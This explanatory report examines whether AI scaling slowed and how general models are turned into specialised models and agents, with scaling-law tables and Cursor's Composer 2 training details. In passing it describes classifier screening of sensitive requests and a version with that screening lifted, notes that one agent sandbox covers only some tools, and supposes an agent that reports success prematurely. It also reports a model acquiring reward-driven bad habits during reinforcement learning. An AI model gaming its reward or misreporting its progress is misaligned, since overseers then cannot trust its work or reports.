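# The shift from scaling general-purpose AI models to specialised models and agents, and what it means for forecasting and oversight

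## What do general-purpose scaling, specialised models and agents mean?

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data that people can use for many kinds of task without retraining it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists large software migrations, three working electronic devices and two solved problems in the physics of black holes, all the work of one underlying model. A specialised model is a model or product built, trained or configured for one field or task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or finding security flaws in software. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and receiving the results as it works toward a goal.

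For years the leading companies improved their general-purpose models mostly by making them bigger. In late 2024 news outlets reported that this was improving the models less than the companies had hoped, and many people concluded that specialised models and agents would come next. People still disagree about whether that shift happened and, if it did, whether the disappointing results were the reason, partly because "scaling" and "specialised" each have several meanings.

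### Weights, training and scale

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. How it calculates these probabilities depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

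*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, divides the making of a model into stages. The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half and about 2.30 if it gave it one tenth. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text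 and does not reliably answer questions.

Post-training is any change the developer makes to the weights after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples; Bengio and colleagues mention a general model trained further on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights toward the attempts that score well. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. After post-training, the developer normally freezes the weights, so even a long and detailed instruction from a user changes only the model's input.

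Scaling a model means giving it more weights, more training data and more computation. Researchers measure training computation in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb estimates six per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to these quantities. They usually use the error from pretraining, so a scaling law does not by itself forecast how well a model will perform a task such as preparing a tax return.

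More recently, "scaling" has also come to include increases in reinforcement learning and in inference compute, the computation a model uses while it is answering or acting. "Reasoning" models use inference compute to write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, the gains since January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and inference compute, though extra computation in pretraining continued to help. Someone who says that scaling has slowed may mean pretraining alone or all three kinds of scaling, and these two claims need quite different evidence.

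### Four things called specialisation

The oldest meaning of "specialised model" is a model that a developer trains from scratch on one kind of data. A famous example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. It was trained on molecular sequences and structures, and it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to a range of jobs, from predicting protein interactions to designing small ring-shaped peptides. But AlphaFold counts as specialised in this report because all those jobs lie within one field.

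A developer can instead take a general-purpose model and train it further on one field. This can be continued pretraining, which means more text prediction on, say, medical journals, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks from the field. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained this way to find and validate exploitable software flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes it as a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Unlike AlphaFold, a model trained this way starts with what the general-purpose model learned in pretraining.

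A general-purpose model can also be specialised without changing its weights, if the developer or customer gives it tools, documents and instructions for a particular field. In June 2026 Anthropic reported giving its general-purpose model Claude Mythos 5 a set of protein-design and bioinformatics tools. Without human assistance, the model chose binding sites, ran the design tools and recovered from failed attempts, and in one comparison it matched or beat skilled human operators. Nine of the 14 protein targets in the study yielded strong candidates for drug design. The additions can be much simpler. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* suggests that programmers write down, in a plain text file, the steps they would take to check a change to a web page, so that the model can carry out the checks. Businesses also sell this kind of specialisation. In *Insiders say the future of AI will be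 smaller and cheaper*, Edwards (2025) quotes an executive at the chip designer Arm who says that her company builds "custom extensions" on top of language models for particular customers' uses.

The last meaning is the easiest to misread, because it involves no added ability. A company can offer the same weights with different refusal limits to a restricted set of users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the same model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests, and an older, weaker model answers those that concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity screening lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders. It also planned a third version of the model for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry screening removed and the cybersecurity screening still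 on. The 5.2 versions of November 2026 keep the arrangement, and organisations apply for access to Mythos.

The difference in measured performance can be total. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers set to block, while the company described the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos 5 as the strongest of any model in the world. The filter caused this gap, though a reader who saw only the two scores might think Mythos had been specially trained in hacking. Outside the screened subjects the two products are nearly indistinguishable, and by Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to the older model.

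Real products combine these methods. GPT-6 Cyber has had further training, and OpenAI restricts it to approved customers, so differences between it and the public GPT-6 Astra may come from the training, its looser limits or both.

### How an agent works

On its own, a language model can only produce output, so it cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and runs the loop that makes the model an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a small invented task can illustrate it.

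Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a function that miscounts the days in February. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools with the format for calling each, a note on permissions (which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask), the current folder, and finally the programmer's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which outputs a request, in the prescribed format, to display the file that contains the function. The harness runs that command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.

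The model now outputs a corrected line, and the harness writes it to the disk. The model then outputs a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, and one fails because the new line treats 1900 as a leap year. The harness adds the error message to the end of the prompt, like everything before it. With that message in its input, the model outputs a second correction and another request to run the tests, which this time pass. The model then outputs an ordinary sentence reporting the fix. Because this output contains no tool request, the harness stops and returns control to the programmer.

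According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step and the harness does everything else, including "deciding when the loop is done". Bolin's account is more exact about how the loop ends. The harness applies a fixed rule, but the model's output determines when that rule takes effect, so a model that reports success too early will end the loop too early.

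The harness does more of the work than it may seem to. In the basic loop, the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single job, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the history grows too long, Codex gives the model a condensed version instead. The harness also enforces permissions, but only for some tools. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

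Jobs vary widely in length. Anthropic's developer documentation estimates that an agent needs two or three passes through the loop to answer a question about which files a folder contains, and dozens of tool calls to restructure a component and update its tests. (Anthropic calls each pass a "turn". Bolin uses the same word for everything from the user's message to the final answer, so the two companies' turn counts are not comparable.) Researchers often measure how much an agent can take on by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On the software benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that Bengio and colleagues cite, the best systems of 2025 had a time horizon of just over two hours at 50% success and only 25 minutes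 at 80%. Models released in 2026 have since passed both figures.

### Specialisation and agency are independent

Specialisation and agency are separate properties, though people often treat specialised models and agents as one development. Specialisation concerns the range of work a system is meant for, and agency concerns whether it acts in a loop or simply returns an output. Some general-purpose systems are agents and some are not, and the same is true of specialised systems.

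| | Returns one output | Runs as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | Claude Fable 5.2, called once without tools | Muse, Meta's personal assistant |
| **Specialised** | CellGemma, Alphabet's model of human cells | GPT-6 Cyber, running in Codex |

CellGemma predicts how human cells will respond to possible treatments, as Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reported in December. Researchers can use its predictions, but it does not order experiments itself. Muse, by contrast, is an agent for everyday errands that users can connect to services such as Gmail. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* found that it worked well although Meta had not built it on one of the most advanced models. According to Mint's *In AI race, software is now winning alongside chips*, the agent software ran on ordinary AMD processors, while the model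 behind it, Muse Spark, ran on Nvidia servers and Meta's own AI chips.

Moving from the left column to the right requires no training. Fable 5.2 becomes an agent as soon as someone runs it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line harness. The distinction between the rows can also be blurred. Programmers are Claude Code's obvious users, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as able to help with anything a person can do from the command line, including writing documents and researching topics.

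### The claim in three parts

The account that took hold after 2024 runs together three statements, and a person could accept any one of them without the others.

The first claim is that scaling has slowed. Its latest prominent version comes from the AI100 panel, a group of experts that a Stanford study convenes every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the panel's November 2026 finding that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now meeting limits in data and computing power, and that the frontier is moving toward reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a fuller summary, says the panel expects the next phase to rest on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel mainly describes a limit on larger training runs, which does not imply that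 models have stopped improving.

The second part is that developers therefore turned to specialised models and agents. In late 2025, Edwards spoke to about a dozen industry insiders who foresaw small agents doing niche tasks. One of them, Babak Hodjat of the technology firm Cognizant, argued that a model needs to be only large enough to follow instructions in a limited domain, use tools and communicate with other agents. Many who make this case sell specialised models or agents. The founder of one such company, New Gradient, argued in TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI* that general models will become common infrastructure, like email, and that a business will gain its advantage from systems built around its own work, such as a camera system that measures rocks on a quarry's conveyor belts.

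There are reasons to specialise that have nothing to do with a slowdown, so the shift need not be a result of one. Khaleej Times' *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (2026), which relies on an executive of the software vendor Zoho, lists cost, governance, predictability and control over data. The New Gradient founder cites the scarcity of training data for unusual industrial work and the large AI companies' preference for features that millions of customers will use. If general models have improved enough to clear Hodjat's threshold cheaply, that progress would itself create a market for small agents.

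The third part is that the change makes AI harder to predict and oversee. On this argument, while companies competed by scaling general models, a forecaster could extend one curve and an examiner could test one set of weights before release. Specialised models may each improve at their own pace. An agent's abilities depend partly on a harness that a customer can alter after the test, and its mistakes are actions, which may take effect before anyone reviews them. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on easier ones, and warn that tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Both points are about general-purpose systems, so the third part still needs evidence that specialisation and agents have made prediction and oversight harder.

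## Did general-purpose scaling slow down?

The belief that scaling had slowed largely began with three news stories in November 2024. The Information published first, and Reuters and Bloomberg followed within about a week.

Bloomberg reported, in a story that TechCentral republished, that OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September on a model it called Orion. Two unnamed people said that Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, for instance on coding questions that were not in its training data, and that OpenAI did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Unnamed OpenAI employees had told The Information, which Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes, that Orion beat earlier models overall and was better at language, but perhaps no better at coding. Three more unnamed people told Bloomberg that Google's next Gemini model was falling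 short of internal expectations. A Google DeepMind spokesman said the company was pleased with its progress.

There were some public signs of trouble with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. By October, Anthropic had removed wording from its website that promised the model "later this year", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not commit to a release date. The explanation again came from an unnamed person, who said that the model did better than its predecessor in tests, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

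Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival company, spoke on the record. Reuters reported him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, though "plateaued" was the reporters' paraphrase. In the remarks they quoted directly, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever.

Apart from Sutskever's remarks, the case for a slowdown rested on a few anonymous insiders who compared new models with expectations that outsiders could not check. They may well have been right, but a model can disappoint the people who paid for it and still follow the scaling laws, because those laws predict diminishing returns.

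### What the formula predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind researchers who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, the average pretraining error per token. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and the third is the error added by finite data. The exponents set how fast these two terms shrink. Ten times as many weights divides the second term by about 2.2, and ten times as much data divides the third by about 1.9.

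People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model with 70 billion weights that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table starts with those two figures, then multiplies both by 10 and by 100. It estimates training compute using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token.

| Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
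| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much computation as the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.12 and the second by 0.06. A company that went from the first row to the third would see its gains halve even though the formula held exactly.

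Even a drop of 0.06 in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is 100 tokens long, and one of them decides whether the answer is right. If training raises the model's probability for that token from 1% to 50%, the model goes from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time, but its average loss over the solution falls by only about 0.04.

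Someone who said in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall could therefore have meant that the scaling law had failed, that each gain required more resources, that good training text was running out, or that AI progress as a whole had slowed. The evidence supports some of these claims more than others.

### Nobody has shown that the law failed

To show a failure, someone would have to train a model of known size on a known amount of data and find its loss above the curve. The stories of November 2024 gave no losses at all. OpenAI published its own two years later, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. (OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

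Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, is on the same curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, dates the release to 27 February 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives its loss as about 0.876. Loss therefore fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by less than half that from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the anonymous sources were right that Orion was the smaller advance. We can't tell whether it was smaller than the scaling law predicts, because OpenAI has not published the computation behind each point. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as support for his long-held view, but he too wanted to see it redrawn against training FLOP.

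OpenAI's data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This plateau counts against the scaling law only if OpenAI was adding a lot of scale at the time. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI was building on much the same pretrained model and putting its effort elsewhere. Raschka similarly says that pretraining never stopped working but was "boring", and that attention had moved to reinforcement learning and harnesses.

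From GPT-5.3 onward, the losses began to fall again, sharply, and dropped below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. Microsoft has since measured a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base, using OpenAI's test data and the same method of splitting text into tokens.

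The shape of the curve is in doubt. OpenAI switched to longer tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected figure would understate the improvement between the two models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the test set is small. Neither problem obviously explains the fall in 2026, which came well after the change of tokens.

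A cleaner test of the law comes from much smaller models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports a series of runs with one recipe, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic found that error on unseen research papers fell from 0.527 to 0.383 bits per byte across these runs, close to a fitted Chinchilla-style curve. The largest run is still far below the scale of the 2024 disappointments, so these results cannot show what happened to Orion.

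### Each gain costs more, unless the recipe improves

The claim about cost was the soundest part of the case for a slowdown, since it follows from the formula. It also fits the complaint that Claude 3.5 Opus was better than its predecessor, but not by enough to justify its cost. Amodei had said that training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2024 and would cost $100 billion in the coming years.

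The supply of computing power has also been growing more slowly than at its peak. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity, meaning the power of the AI chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A hundredfold increase in sales would take about two and a half years at the earlier rate and five at the present one. If training runs grew in step with chip sales, companies would need twice as long to move down each row of the table. Epoch sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

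However, the constants in the formula apply to one training recipe, and developers keep changing their recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of these changes. They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs in the study used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make very large runs possible.

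Anthropic's figures suggest that efficiency matters at the frontier too. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated a disclosure by his co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than twice the figure in the middle row of the table. Outsiders had assumed far more. Epoch AI's trend for leading language models, which Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, shows training computation growing about fivefold a year since 2020, and *Over eight months of progress in two* guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos. That guess could still be right, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models.

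Pretraining is still improving at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI credits part of its gain to investment in computing, but Anthropic's disclosure makes it doubtful that ever-larger training runs account for most of its progress. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic also chose to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

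### Text may be running out

Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding on a shortage of good text, and Amodei said such a shortage could derail progress. In the formula, if D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.163, and the loss can never fall below about 1.85 however large the model grows. No model trained on that much data could reach the loss of 1.81 in the table's middle row.

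Developers can respond by filtering the text they have, buying more, or generating synthetic text with other models. In 2024 Lila Tretikov, an AI strategist at the investment firm New Enterprise Associates, told Bloomberg that synthetic data supplied quantity but that unique, high-quality data was hard to get without human guidance. Patel and Han consider it an open question whether synthetic data will help much. If it doesn't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because people are not writing another internet's worth of text and sorting a fixed collection can improve it only so far. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

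The AI100 panel still listed data among the limits on scaling in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for a data limit inside Anthropic that autumn and found no evidence that one would hold the company back over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. A data shortage is therefore a reasonable worry about the future, but the claim that it has already caused a slowdown has little support beyond the two anonymous people who blamed it for Orion's coding performance.

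### Overall progress sped up

When the slowdown stories appeared, OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which undercut their broader implication that AI progress was slowing. The model relied on reinforcement learning and extra inference compute. Noam Brown, who worked on it, illustrated the value of inference compute with his earlier poker research, in which letting a program compute for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is an unusually favourable case, but extra inference compute also improved language models.

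OpenAI's own models show how much. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Main change from GPT-4o | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | more pretraining | about 0.88 | 137 |
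| o1 | reasoning | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | more reasoning | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, so extra pretraining still helped. But o1's gain was one and a half times as large, with almost no change in loss, and o3's was more than twice as large. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, also with nearly the same loss, scored 130, 133 and 140. On this account, pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning builds on what a pretrained model can already do. Kaplan describes loss as giving a lower bound on ability, not an upper one.

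Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. On that estimate, progress had already been accelerating for seven months when the newspapers reported a slowdown. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the data cannot separate their effects.

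Hardware has also shifted towards running agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because agents with long histories need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic, and Nvidia's newer chips improved most in memory and links. A Russian report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the year to mid-2026. It also says that a leading chip, when tested with one real model, delivered only about half the throughput that Epoch's method implied, and that Epoch expects growth to slow.

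METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on the current pace. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to details quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, progress on the benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

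The size of this acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust. Still, even the lowest of these figures is an acceleration, so anyone claiming that progress slowed would have to argue that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

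Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that shows much weaker performance and slower growth on real work than on benchmarks. If he is right, forecasters have overestimated what the models can do. That would not mean that models were improving more slowly in 2026 than in 2024, since he does not report a fall in the rate of progress.

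Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more fundamental objection. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports his estimate that a large language model trains on about 60 terabytes of text, while a four-year-old child has taken in nearly 100 terabytes through the eyes alone. He concludes that more text will not give AI an understanding of the physical world, and that it needs to learn from simulation and interaction. His argument is about the eventual limit of scaling language models, so it could be correct even while those models improve quickly at mathematics and programming.

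The sceptics' best argument for a future slowdown is that scaling up reinforcement learning becomes more expensive as its share of the training budget grows. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only 9%. When it takes half, the same increase makes the total cost five and a half times as high. *METR Time Horizons* argues on these grounds that the fast pace of the reasoning era was partly a one-time gain, and that progress would probably return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. METR's data from Anthropic showed no sign of this slowdown by October 2026.

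## How is a general model turned into a specialised one?

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a coding application of the same name, released a specialised model called Composer 2. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had made public, and trained it further on programming. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes each step.

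Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation to run than its size suggests. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them each time.

Cursor compared Kimi with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. It tested how much they knew about programming, how well they tracked a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi came first on knowledge, with 83.2%, but DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the models' agent scores because reinforcement learning would change their abilities as agents so much.

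### Continued pretraining adds knowledge

Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi on a mix of text that was mostly code. It used most of the computation on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000. It finished with a short round of fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. The model's error on Cursor's own code fell steadily, though each drop of the same size took more training than the last.

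Cursor tested whether this helps an agent by giving three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies with a lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Rush concludes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent. Three copies of one model are weak evidence for "reliably", but the result makes sense because reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do.

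Cursor's earlier releases also suggest that the extra pretraining mattered. Cursor reports that it used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, and that the score on its own benchmark, CursorBench, rose from 38.0 to 44.2. Composer 2, the first version with continued pretraining, scored 61.3. Cursor also changed its reinforcement learning between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, so the whole 17-point rise cannot be credited to pretraining.

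### Reinforcement learning teaches the model to do the job

In the next stage, the model attempted each coding task several times. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make attempts that scored above the average of that group more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Many developers also divide each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Cursor does not, because this can magnify trivial differences. Suppose four attempts are all correct, but one is slightly untidy, so they score 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The untidy attempt is 0.015 below average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that into 1.73, so the attempt would influence training more than a plainly wrong attempt does in a group where half succeed.

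The model made its attempts in a copy of the harness that Cursor's customers use, with equivalent tools. This was meant to make training as close as possible to real use, so that the model would not have to adapt to unfamiliar tools after release. When a long attempt no longer fit in the context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward applied to the summary as well as the code, so training made the model less likely to write summaries that lost vital information.

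Cursor also rewarded good style and penalised wasted effort. Its penalty for an attempt of length x (a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns) is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set how sharply the curve bends. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from length 0 to 3 costs 2 points, and so does going from 8 to 15. Extra steps therefore cost more on an easy task than on a long one. Even so, the model picked up bad habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct behaviour of this kind.

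A single score at the end makes it hard to tell which of several hundred actions went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise signal that the company added for that model, which was released in May 2026 and built on the same Kimi weights. When the model called a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a list of available tools just before the mistake and recorded how the model's probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce those improved probabilities without the list.

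Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved, and took this as evidence of new solutions. But greater reliability alone can raise the best score over a few attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. If its success rate rises to 50%, that chance rises to 94%, even though the model could already solve the task.

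### The gain was largest on Cursor's own test

The table gives the scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The models' own developers reported the scores in brackets. Cursor measured the others, except the first Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from the public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
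| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 (65.4) | 75.8 (77.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |

Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi, by 25 points on CursorBench and by 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, it gained nearly 9 points over the score Cursor measured for Kimi, but less than 1 point over the score Moonshot measured.

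Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions. It had good reasons to want its own test, since public tasks leak into training data and tend to be small. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter. But the test is internal, and Cursor ran it in the harness used to train Composer 2 but not Kimi. Some of the 25 points probably reflect familiarity with Cursor's tools.

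A private test can also leak into training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that Cursor accidentally trained a later model on an old copy of its own codebase, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. The benchmark also changes over time. Cursor scored Composer 2 at 61.3% at launch and Composer 2.5 at 63.2%, but it tested Composer 2.5 on a harder version, on which Composer 2 scored only 52.2%. Comparing the launch scores would therefore miss most of the improvement.

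Outside testing supports the broader claim that Composer is competitive. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third, with 63 points, on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's harness and at a high reasoning setting.

### Specialising can damage other abilities

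A model's abilities depend on the same weights. When every training example comes from one field, the algorithm adjusts those weights to reduce error in that field, without accounting for any loss of ability in others. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, measured this problem in two models with 8 billion weights each. They fine-tuned all the weights on 393,000 examples from medicine and the same number from law, then tested the models in both fields and on ten general tasks, such as commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. They also tested a remedy called upcycling. The table gives average scores.

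| Model | General tasks | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 67.79 | 66.18 | 60.30 |
| after plain fine-tuning | 51.60 | 50.69 | 53.88 |
| after upcycling | 68.82 | 68.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen-3-8B, before | 67.99 | 71.17 | 66.39 |
| after plain fine-tuning | 64.97 | 69.55 | 69.11 |
| after upcycling | 70.08 | 73.34 | 72.15 |

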